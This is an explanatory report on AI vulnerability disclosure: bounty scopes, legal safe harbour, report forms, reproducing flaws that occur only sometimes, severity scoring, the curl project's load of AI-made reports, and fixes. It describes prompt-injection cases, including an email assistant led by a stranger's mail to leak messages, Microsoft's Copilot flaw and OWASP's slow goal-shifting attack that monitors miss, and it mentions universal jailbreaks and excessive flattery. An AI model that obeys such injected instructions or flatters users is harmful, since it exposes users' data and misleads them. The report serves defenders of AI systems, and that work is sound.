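Anthropic and OpenAI now both run one bounty for security and another for safety. Where a report belongs depends on the kind of flaw:

| Flaw | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that exposes other users' data | Security bounty | Security bounty |
| Prompt injection that makes an assistant leak data | Probably the security bounty, though its policy doesn't name this case | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time |
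| Jailbreak that works on many requests about biological threats | Safety bounty, by application | Occasional private bounties, by application |
| Other jailbreaks | Email address for model safety | Outside the public bounties |
| Harmful advice | Email address for model safety | Form for reporting content, with a reward possible only in special cases |

The rule that an attack must work half the time presumably saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results they can't reproduce. But it excludes some flaws that matter, such as the one left in the retrained email assistant, which still obeyed a stranger one time in fifty.

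Google and Microsoft were among the nine companies that actively invited reports about AI flaws in the study by Piao and colleagues. Google had a dedicated channel for abuse risks and rated reports by their impact and probability. It excluded jailbreaks, reasoning that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to eliminate. Microsoft published a separate severity scale for AI flaws and described the types it accepted, so testers can judge what counts better than they could from a bare list.

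The argument for a wider scope is that jailbreaks can be dangerous and people who find them have few places to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its writers, who found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Because there can be so many, providers hesitate to pay for each one. A sensible compromise is to accept every report but pay for only some, as Anthropic does by giving an email address for jailbreaks that its security bounty excludes.

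The policy also has to set rules for testing. In the May 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts, asks testers to go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and bars them from keeping any data they come across. Under rules like these, the researcher in the email case would open two accounts and send the instructions from one to the other instead of to the law firm's inbox. If a company closes many serious reports as out of scope and can't say where they went next, its scope is too narrow or its other channels aren't working.

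### Protection from legal action

Testing an AI system may break its terms of service, since some terms ban reverse engineering or automated data collection. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, agrees with Longpre and Appel that broad readings of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test or report in good faith from legal action or penalties. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

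These promises vary in strength. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, treats research that follows its policy as authorised under US computer crime and copyright law. It promises not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith violations, and exempts researchers from some of its own site rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. It generally presumes good faith in people who follow its rules.

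Some discretion is reasonable, because a thief who is caught can claim to have been doing research. But GitHub's wording is more useful to an honest tester, who can check in advance whether a plan follows the policy instead of depending on what a company later decides about their motives. A statement that the research was authorised may also help if a prosecutor investigates, whereas a promise not to sue binds only the company that made it.

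Anthropic's promise is unclear on two points. It covers legal action but includes nothing about closing the tester's account, which may be the more likely penalty for someone who studies AI models. It also covers only research that follows the policy, and it's unclear whether that includes a jailbreak that is out of scope under the policy but that Anthropic asks people to report by email.

A provider cannot give permission on behalf of its customers or other companies whose systems a test touches. A published programme doesn't guarantee good treatment either, as York's council showed when it reported a researcher to the police. Weak protection is hard for a company to notice because the people it deters never send a report. One clue is that reports arrive only through coordinators or lawyers, or from people who won't give their names.

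### Anonymous reports

Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously: Anthropic's disclosure form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Anonymity matters most to people who risk retaliation. An employee at the law firm might know that the assistant leaks messages but not want the firm to find out who reported it.

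The recipient of a report without contact details can't ask questions, check the reporter's claims or agree on a publication date. The experts Longpre and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the benefits of allowing such reports outweighed these drawbacks. The researchers decided to make contact details optional and explain how providing them helps.

There are options between named and anonymous reporting. A company can learn the reporter's name and keep it confidential, as Anthropic promises to do unless the law requires otherwise. It can let reporters use a pseudonym on a bounty platform, where they can still exchange messages with the company. A coordinator can also act as an intermediary, and in the EU the NIS 2 directive lets people ask to report a vulnerability anonymously to a national CSIRT.

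It is difficult to pay people who report anonymously, since a company has to know whom it is paying. Anthropic's rules exclude anyone on a US sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions. These exclusions are in the research rules, so they could affect a person's legal protection even if that person asks for no money.

A channel that never receives reports from employees or customers of the companies that use the product may require too much identification. If many anonymous reports stall because nobody can answer a follow-up question, the channel needs a way to exchange messages without revealing names.

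### Payment

Companies can offer outside reporters nothing, public credit or money. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend on its own security work. Of the 33 public bounties in their sample that gave prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

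OpenAI has since raised the maximum reward in its security bounty to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It announced the changes in November 2026. According to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, the maximum consists of $100,000 for an exceptional find plus bonuses, while an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000.

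Bounties for jailbreaks are smaller and come with more conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, up from a maximum of $15,000 when Anthropic expanded an earlier version in 2024. Testers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a copy of the latest model with its safeguards. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets past all five of its biological safety questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That offer covered one model in one app, lasted about three months and also required an application.

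Both companies require participants in these programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a working jailbreak for biological threats secret is sensible, but Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even after it has resolved them. On a plain reading, a participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model can't tell the rival unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's security bounty, by contrast, leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

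People who test for a living will look for flaws that pay, so a provider that rewards only reports of data theft may hear little about bad medical advice and wrongly conclude that the advice is fine. Unexplained decisions are another problem. According to the essay, nobody outside OpenAI can see which safety reports it has accepted or why, which makes it hard to judge whether a week of testing is worth the effort.

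### What the form asks

Adding fields to a form gives the recipient more information, but fewer people finish it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems, whose forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). The number of required fields, which matters more to the reporter, ranges from 4 to about 20.

Longer forms seem to bring diminishing returns. Longpre and colleagues also counted how many kinds of information each form covers, such as the date of discovery or the steps to reproduce the flaw. The 53-field form covers 19 kinds, while the 7-field form covers 11. The comparison is rough because a single text box can hold a careful account or one useless line.

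The survey has limits. The researchers chose prominent systems, including four forms from three large AI developers, so it provides little evidence about smaller providers. They looked at most of the forms in the second half of 2025, and companies change them often. They also designed a competing form, FLARE-AI, and chose the features on which they compared it with the others.

#### Version, access route and location

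Most of the forms ask for little about the system beyond the model's name, which is often not enough to find the fault. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product.

Each of these details helps the provider find the cause. The provider can use the version to check whether a later update has already changed the behaviour. The access route shows which instructions, filters and connected tools were involved. If the email attack works in the assistant but not when the researcher sends the same text directly to the model, the fault may lie in how the assistant passes along incoming mail. An engineer who doesn't know the access route might test the model by itself, see nothing wrong and close the report.

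The reporter's location matters mainly for legal reasons. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted to know the country because of their duties under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Some also wanted a way to find the exact session in their logs.

#### One form for several recipients

Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it separately to each of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI is meant to let people do it once. It works as follows:

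1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The answers to the questions about harm and bad intent determine the type of report. On 3 March the email flaw would be a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it but nobody had been harmed. After 2 April it would be a security incident.
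3. The reporter identifies the system and describes the flaw. The form shows only the questions that fit the type of report, so someone describing harmful advice doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. Six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.
4. The form displays the provider's policies that the flaw may violate, based on the system the reporter selected.
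5. The reporter downloads the finished report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The form suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases that should receive it, and the reporter decides which of them do.

The site doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form's design in mid-2025. People who report flaws wanted few required questions, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. Recipients also preferred fixed categories that software can sort, but reporters wanted room to describe problems that fit none of them. Some experts favoured a separate form for each company, with questions specific to its products, and others wanted a single form for all companies to help reveal shared flaws. Academics pointed out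 that a single severity rating doesn't work for a fault like excessive flattery, which may do little harm to any one user but a great deal across millions. The form now asks about individual and societal harm separately.

An early version had a field called "policy violations". Some experts thought this sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing, so the researchers changed it to "potential policy violations".

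Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration, which so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. Anyone can use it to write a report, but they will usually have to send it themselves. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, expects FLARE-AI to become part of a wider system for reporting AI vulnerabilities. Security researchers tested early versions on real flaws they had already found and helped remove confusing parts. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. It doesn't produce the notifications that regulators require, so a provider can't use it to meet its legal duties.

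#### Images that are illegal to possess

A good report normally includes evidence, but saving or sending that evidence can cause serious legal trouble if an image generator has produced child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images, including synthetic ones, can be a crime whatever the person's intentions. A researcher who saves an example to prove the flaw may break the law, and may break it again by attaching the image to a report. The provider's staff would then have illegal material in their inbox.

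Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this. Google sends researchers to its separate process for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about such content in its opening questions and, if the answer is yes, blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

Child safety experts recommended two tracks for reports. Evidence would go only to a specialised body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, which would also explain how to send it. The developer would get a report that names the model and the risk but contains no images or prompts. Some experts wanted no free text in that report, because a detailed description might itself be illegal. They also advised showing the warning under several headings, since one person may file the problem under sexual content and another under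 harm to children.

A company whose ordinary inbox receives such images needs to put the warning before the upload page of its form, because a reporter who has reached that page has already saved the file.

### What the reporter hears afterwards

At a minimum, a provider can confirm that a report has arrived. It can also promise updates, explain its decision, let the reporter check the fix and agree on a publication date. Each step takes staff time, but silence frustrates researchers. Piao and colleagues note that the frustrations researchers mention most consistently are slow replies, disputes about severity and a lack of feedback. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit to a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of those that don't.

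Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to do its best to keep the reporter informed. It sets no deadline of its own for a fix. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to follow the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty, and to tell nobody about the flaw until Anthropic gives written permission.

The company is stricter when it finds flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time before the company publishes from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. But a researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic and hears nothing has no date after which its policy clearly allows them to publish. A model may take longer to retrain than a program takes to patch, which would justify a longer deadline but not the lack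 of one.

A report's final status can also be wrong. In December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a news item on a Greek technology site, relayed a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked two jailbreaks he reported as resolved, although one still worked months later with the same prompts. He also said the company didn't answer his further messages. This is one side's account, and a later update could have brought back a flaw that Anthropic had fixed. Whether the flaw had returned or was never fixed, the company needed to know that the jailbreak worked. Providers could reduce the risk of a wrong status by defining "resolved", naming the version in which they tested the fix and letting the reporter reopen the case.

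### What the Cyber Resilience Act will require

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of products that the Act covers will have to name a contact point, give an address for vulnerability reports and have a disclosure policy. A chatbot that answers security questions won't be enough by itself. The address must also accept reports about third-party components, and manufacturers must enforce their policies, which should make it harder to defend a page that nobody maintains.

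The 96 AI companies without a channel for outside reports would each need one before selling a new installed app in the EU. But those that offer only a website will often fall outside the Act.

The Act leaves most of the other choices to the manufacturer. It doesn't require manufacturers to pay reporters, accept anonymous reports or promise not to sue, although a recital mentions bounties as an option. It doesn't prescribe a form or set a deadline for replying. A provider could probably comply with a monitored email address and a short policy.

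## Checking and rating a report

Someone has to triage the reports that arrive at that address, which means sorting them by validity, severity and urgency. Checking validity is often quick with ordinary software, because an engineer can follow the reporter's steps and see whether the fault appears. But a language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is only weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. Many teams also have less time for each report than they used to, because AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them.

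### How many tries a flaw needs

Take the retrained email assistant, which still obeys a stranger's instructions one time in fifty. If a flaw appears with probability p in each try, it stays hidden with probability 1 − p in one try and (1 − p)^n in n independent tries. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the assistant, p is 0.02:

| Tries | Chance of seeing the flaw at least once |
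|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 149 | 95% |

If an attack works about 2% of the time, an engineer who gives up after ten tries will miss it 82% of the time. For an attack that works half the time, the minimum for OpenAI's safety bounty, five tries give at least a 95% chance of seeing it work.

If the engineer tries 300 times and the flaw never appears, it could still exist at a low rate. A flaw with a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean tries in a row about 5% of the time, so the test rules out only rates above roughly 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tries gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that confidence. Showing that a flaw appears less than once in 10,000 tries therefore takes about 30,000 clean tries.

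Rare flaws still matter in a popular product. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 uses will appear about 1,000 times in ten million uses, yet a test of 300 tries has only a 3% chance of revealing it.

All these figures assume that the tries are independent and resemble real use. If the provider's system reuses a stored answer when a prompt is repeated, 149 tries may provide no more evidence than one. A flaw that appears only late in long conversations may not show up in short tests, however many the engineer runs.

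### What to record

A failure rate applies only to the setup in which someone measured it. To reproduce a flaw, the provider needs:

- the exact model version and the date
- the settings, such as the thinking mode and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- the standing instructions, and the tools the model could use
- the whole conversation, including any files, emails or stored memories that the model read
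- the number of tries and the number of successes

The provider may have to look up some of this in its logs, because outsiders often can't see the standing instructions.

The number of successes and tries is easy to supply and very useful. Suppose a researcher reports three successes in 150 tries and the provider gets none in 150. Bad luck could explain the difference, but if the true success rate is 2%, the provider would get no successes only about 5% of the time. The engineer should check for a difference in version or settings before concluding that the researcher was wrong.

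A report's urgency depends partly on what the reporter plans to do. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Of the 12 reporting systems in that survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

### Rating severity

The usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A formula turns the answers into a score.

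Two expert assessors can still disagree. Microsoft rated the 2025 flaw in its Copilot assistant, which let an outsider extract data with an email, 9.3 (critical). NIST, the US standards agency, rated it 7.5 (high). Both assessments appear in the record kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. They agreed that the attack was simple, needed no account, worked without any action by the victim, and badly damaged confidentiality. But Microsoft also judged that the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. Changing only NIST's judgement about spread would raise its score to 8.6. Spread is hard to judge for an AI assistant because the boundary between the assistant and the mailbox it reads isn't obvious.

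In August 2023 Microsoft (2023) added classes for AI flaws to its severity scale. The ratings depend mainly on what the attacker gains. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without the victim doing anything, and as important, one level lower, if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately. The law firm's flaw would be critical, because the assistant sent the messages without any action by the victim.

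These classes are quicker to apply than CVSS and leave less room for argument. Microsoft says it also considers how easy an attack is, but its table doesn't specify how much a low success rate should count.

#### A score for AI agents

OWASP, a software security foundation, has proposed a score for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act using tools. Version 0.8 of the OWASP proposal, from March 2026, starts with the CVSS score and moves it towards 10 according to how much freedom the agent has:

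AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 when protections are weak and falls to 0.67 when they are strong and tested.

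In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection over a long series of messages to shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. The attack's CVSS score is 2.1 (low) because it takes skill and does limited damage. The assistant scores 6.5 for its features, partly because it remembers earlier sessions and people monitoring it would not notice the change. The increase is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, which brings the total to 7.1 (high).

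The two scores differ because CVSS rates the flaw by itself and AIVSS rates it inside a particular agent. About 70% of the final score comes from the agent's features. OWASP concludes that in such a case the company should restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because patching the flaw alone would achieve little. Microsoft would probably class the same attack as a content issue and give it no severity rating.

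It is hard to say which rating is right without knowing what people use the assistant for. Inaccurate results are a nuisance in film recommendations and dangerous in drug doses, but neither calculation accounts for the use. A model provider often can't know how the assistant is used, so its customers may have to do part of the rating.

AIVSS may also produce too many high scores. OWASP's ten worked examples range from low to critical under CVSS, but under AIVSS seven are critical and three are high. This is partly because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed weak protections. With strong protections, the slow prompt injection would fall to 4.7 (medium). Still, a scale that rates almost everything high or critical does little to help a team decide what to fix first.

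The formula also gives a higher score to an agent whose behaviour varies more, yet it has no term for how often the attack works. An attack that succeeds once in fifty tries could get the same score as one that always succeeds. Until a better scale exists, providers could record the measured success rate and the number of uses next to whichever severity rating they choose.

### Reports that AI finds or writes

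The most detailed public figures on AI-generated reports concern ordinary software. They come from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and servers. *High-Quality Chaos*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes two very different surges of reports.

During 2025, curl's bug bounty attracted many reports of flaws that an AI had made up. In slides from a talk, Stenberg estimated that these accounted for 30–70% of submissions, but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and switched reporting platforms the same day. Less than two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email that fewer reports were coming in but that some were still junk. Because both changes happened at once, the drop may not have been due to the end of payments.

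The second flood of reports consists mostly of real problems. From March 2026, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg found that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the project had confirmed 81 by November. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

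Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl on 5 November. The maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it described. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability. A company that publishes its share of "valid" reports should say whether it counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities.

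A project that rejects every AI-assisted report can miss valuable ones. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same service reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

Vulnerability databases also have to handle many records. GCVE's quality rating for Microsoft covers 4,921 records over 180 days, or about 27 a day from a single company. Disputes can also take months. In February 2026 a reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE catalogue, because curl had refused to assign a CVE number to a bug it had already fixed. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after the appeal. This is only one case, but each such dispute takes time the team could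 spend on open flaws.

### How a backlog grows

A team spends time checking every report and, when a report is true, more time fixing the problem. Suppose the team has 40 hours a week, checking a report takes one hour, and fixing a real problem takes ten.

| Reports in a week | Real problems | Hours to check | Hours to fix | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before the flood | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
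| 20, mostly junk | 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20, of better quality | 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 5, after a perfect filter removes the false ones | 5 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The team can keep up with the junk reports, though they waste a lot of its time. The better reports put it 15 hours further behind each week, even if a filter removes every false one without taking any of the team's time. After half a year, the backlog is 390 hours, so a new report handled in order waits almost ten weeks. If the weekly load then drops to 30 hours, the team needs another 39 weeks to catch up.

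Stenberg describes the same problem at curl. He writes that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive, and that each report may require a patch, a search for when the bug first appeared and a public advisory. Stenberg (2026) told readers of his weekly email that in June the security reports kept him from reviewing other changes to the program. Eleven of the bugs in the November batch were still open when he wrote about it.

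An AI provider could need even longer to check a report, since one hour may not be enough to test a flaw that appears in 2% of tries. Junk reports are also harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl can usually close a report if the reporter's test program has no effect, but a report about a chatbot may still be true even if the reporter's prompt does nothing in ten tries.

### What can reduce the load

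A refundable deposit would make it expensive to send hundreds of careless reports. But it would also cost careful people money if it were refunded only for confirmed vulnerabilities. About 85% of the reports curl receives aren't confirmed as vulnerabilities, though many of those describe real bugs. A deposit would also shut out people who want to remain anonymous or can't easily pay across borders.

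A provider that gave priority to reporters with a good record would put most newcomers at the back of the queue, including a customer who happens to find one serious flaw and never reports another. Most of curl's reports come from people reporting to it for the first time, according to Stenberg. Banning people for proven abuse does less harm. Curl has used instant bans and public shaming, and has asked people to declare their use of AI, while trying to stay open to everyone.

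Requiring proof is probably the best way to filter out junk reports. Stenberg asks reporters for a program that triggers the flaw and a short opening paragraph written by a person. Such programs used to be hard to write, but AI tools can produce good ones, so the requirement now excludes fewer honest reporters. For an AI flaw, the equivalent is a script that repeats the attempt and a count of the successes. An employee at the law firm who saw a message leak once could supply neither, so providers should handle reports with proof sooner but still read those without it.

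Automated checking suits AI flaws because a computer can run the same prompt 149 times overnight. Another model can then judge the answers, but its error rate must be lower than the flaw rate the provider wants to measure. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 300 harmless answers will produce about three false alarms and look like a flaw with a 1% rate. A report about prompt injection may also contain text that manipulates the model reading it. AI tools often mistake bugs for vulnerabilities, so a person should review any decision to close a report.

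A narrower scope reduces both checking and fixing, but leaves some problems unaddressed. Curl now refuses to treat very unlikely combinations of settings as vulnerabilities, which seems reasonable because hardly any users would encounter them. It can't dismiss every minor vulnerability, since a reporter can appeal and get a CVE number anyway. Some AI providers exclude jailbreaks or false statements, which are whole classes of problems that users encounter every day. Piao and colleagues found that these are the two kinds of flaw policies most often exclude.

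Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions to curl in recent years have been below high severity. Attackers see the flaws earlier, which Stenberg accepts as an unavoidable drawback. This drawback would be greater for a jailbreak with no reliable fix.

In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. They could do this because they are volunteers who don't owe their users fixes. An AI provider covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can't safely do the same, because its deadline for notifying the authorities of an attack still applies during a break, and from December 2027 it will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay.

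## Fixing a flaw and warning others who share it

A provider that has confirmed a flaw can often make an attack harder within hours, but a complete fix may take months or never arrive. Other companies may have the same flaw. EU law doesn't require the provider to warn its competitors, so the person who found the flaw often has to warn them.

### Choosing a remedy

The email assistant's provider has at least six ways to stop strangers from giving the assistant orders. The times below are rough estimates for a model that runs on the provider's own servers.

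| Remedy | Time needed | Completeness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Hours to weeks | Can be complete if the fault is in ordinary code | May break other features |
| Input or output filter | Days | Partial, since attackers can look for wording it misses | Blocks some harmless messages and slows the product |
| Changed instructions | Hours | Weak, because the model may not follow them | Can alter unrelated answers |
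| Fewer permissions | Hours to days | Complete for the actions removed | The product does less |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Usually makes the flaw rarer without eliminating it | Can change other behaviour, such as how often the model refuses |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Complete on the provider's servers | Customers lose the product |

Providers can use a fast remedy while they prepare a better one. An update released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to reduce the problem quickly, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because the earlier version didn't have the flaw. Rolling back does little for prompt injection, since older models are vulnerable to it too.

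Neither filters nor retraining stops every attack, so a patient attacker can still succeed. Suppose the retrained assistant obeys one malicious email in 50, and a new filter stops nine out of ten of those. The attack now succeeds once in 500 tries, but someone who sends 500 emails still has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the tries are independent. The filter may also block real mail. If it wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages and the law firm receives 2,000 a day, the firm will miss 20 of them, and one could contain a court deadline.

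The best first step in this case is to require a person's approval before the assistant sends mail, because that safeguard doesn't depend on the model or a filter recognising the attack. But it takes away part of what the firm paid for, and busy staff may approve messages without reading them. The provider could restore automatic sending later if the retrained model does well enough in tests.

### Retesting, and a fix that took five months

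A fix that stops the reported email may not stop variants of it, because the model or filter may have learned to recognise only that email's wording. Testers therefore need to try the same attack in other languages, in attachments and in longer conversations. An attack that works 2% of the time takes 149 tries to detect with 95% confidence, so checking twenty variants to that standard takes almost 3,000 tries. Testers should hide some of the variants from the people who build the fix, who may otherwise fit it to the test.

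The provider also has to check that the assistant still handles ordinary mail properly, and should repeat both sets of tests after every update, since further training can bring back an old flaw.

Microsoft's first attempt to fix the 2025 email flaw in its Copilot assistant was not enough. Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June after fixing its servers. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by the flaw.

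At least 131 days passed between the report and publication. Aim considered this unusually long and blamed it partly on the novelty of the flaw, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft. Aim could have published after 90 days but waited for the full fix. No known harm resulted, but during those months customers didn't know that they might want to restrict what the assistant could read.

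### Copies that nobody can recall

None of this helps much once people have downloaded a model's weights. The provider can release a corrected version and ask sites that host the old one to take it down, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. Some of those people will have trained the model further and passed on the result under another name. A filter won't fix the problem either, because whoever runs a copy can remove the filter.

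Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, a programming language whose developers had to fix two critical flaws in October 2026. At least 758,000 of these addresses (15%) ran versions that the PHP project no longer updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched.

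The owner of an outdated web server has a reason to update it, and so does a company whose downloaded model contains a hidden trigger, because the company is the likely victim. But someone who keeps an old model because it helps with fraud benefits from the flaw and will ignore any warning. For flaws of this kind, the provider's last chance to fix the model is before release.

### Who else needs to know

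Deployers need a warning even when the provider has already fixed its servers. The law firm has to find out whether its messages leaked before the fix, so it needs to know what the attack did, when it became possible, when it stopped working and what traces it leaves in the logs. If the fix is partial, the firm also needs to know which features to switch off. A provider that only tells customers they don't have to do anything leaves out most of this information.

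A deployer can't act on a warning about a model if it doesn't know it uses that model. When PHP released its patches, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A firm that buys an assistant from a reseller may find it just as hard to learn whose model the assistant runs on.

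The makers of connected tools may be able to help fix the flaw. If the assistant also reads a shared calendar, a stranger could put instructions in a meeting invitation. The calendar's maker could label text from outside the firm or give the assistant read-only access to events.

Other AI providers need to know about transferable flaws, which work against several companies' systems. How a flaw spread determines who can fix it:

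- If several apps call the same hosted model, its provider can fix the model for all of them.
- If they run copies of the same downloaded weights, each company has to replace its own copy.
- If different models fail in the same way because their developers used similar designs or training methods, each developer needs its own fix and its own tests.

A prompt injection fix that works for one AI assistant may not work for another, but a description of the attack is usually useful to every company that builds assistants.

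### Why the reporter does the work

A provider that receives a report has several reasons not to share it with competitors. Doing so would help them, and the provider's lawyers may worry about competition law or about admitting a weakness. The provider may have promised the reporter confidentiality. It often doesn't know which competitors have the flaw, and testing their products could break their terms of service. Some providers, including Anthropic, ask the reporter to contact each affected company instead.

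This leaves one person with a lot of unpaid work. A researcher whose finding affects twelve companies has to fill in the forms, answer twelve sets of questions and get everyone to accept one publication date. If the companies had to settle the date among themselves, 66 pairs of companies would have to agree. A coordinator only has to deal with the twelve companies and the researcher. It can also ask companies about their systems without revealing the attack, and they are probably more willing to reply to a name they know than to a stranger.

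A shared channel would go further by making the first company to receive a report responsible for forwarding it, so the researcher would only have to report the flaw once. This only works if the rules specify in advance what recipients may do with the information, since few companies would send details of an unfixed flaw to a rival that might use them in its marketing.

### The channels that exist

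CERT/CC is the most established coordinator that takes reports about AI, and anyone can submit one. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. This is close to what a researcher with a transferable flaw needs, but CERT/CC can't make a company reply or fix anything, and it can notify only the companies it identifies.

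AI companies have a private channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. They share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks as an example
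- threats, such as who is trying to gain access to models and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, testing models and fixing their own systems. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. These measures address companies' main reasons for withholding reports.

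The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year. It doesn't say how many flaws were shared or fixed, so outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The agreement may be compatible with that finding, because private sharing leaves little public evidence.

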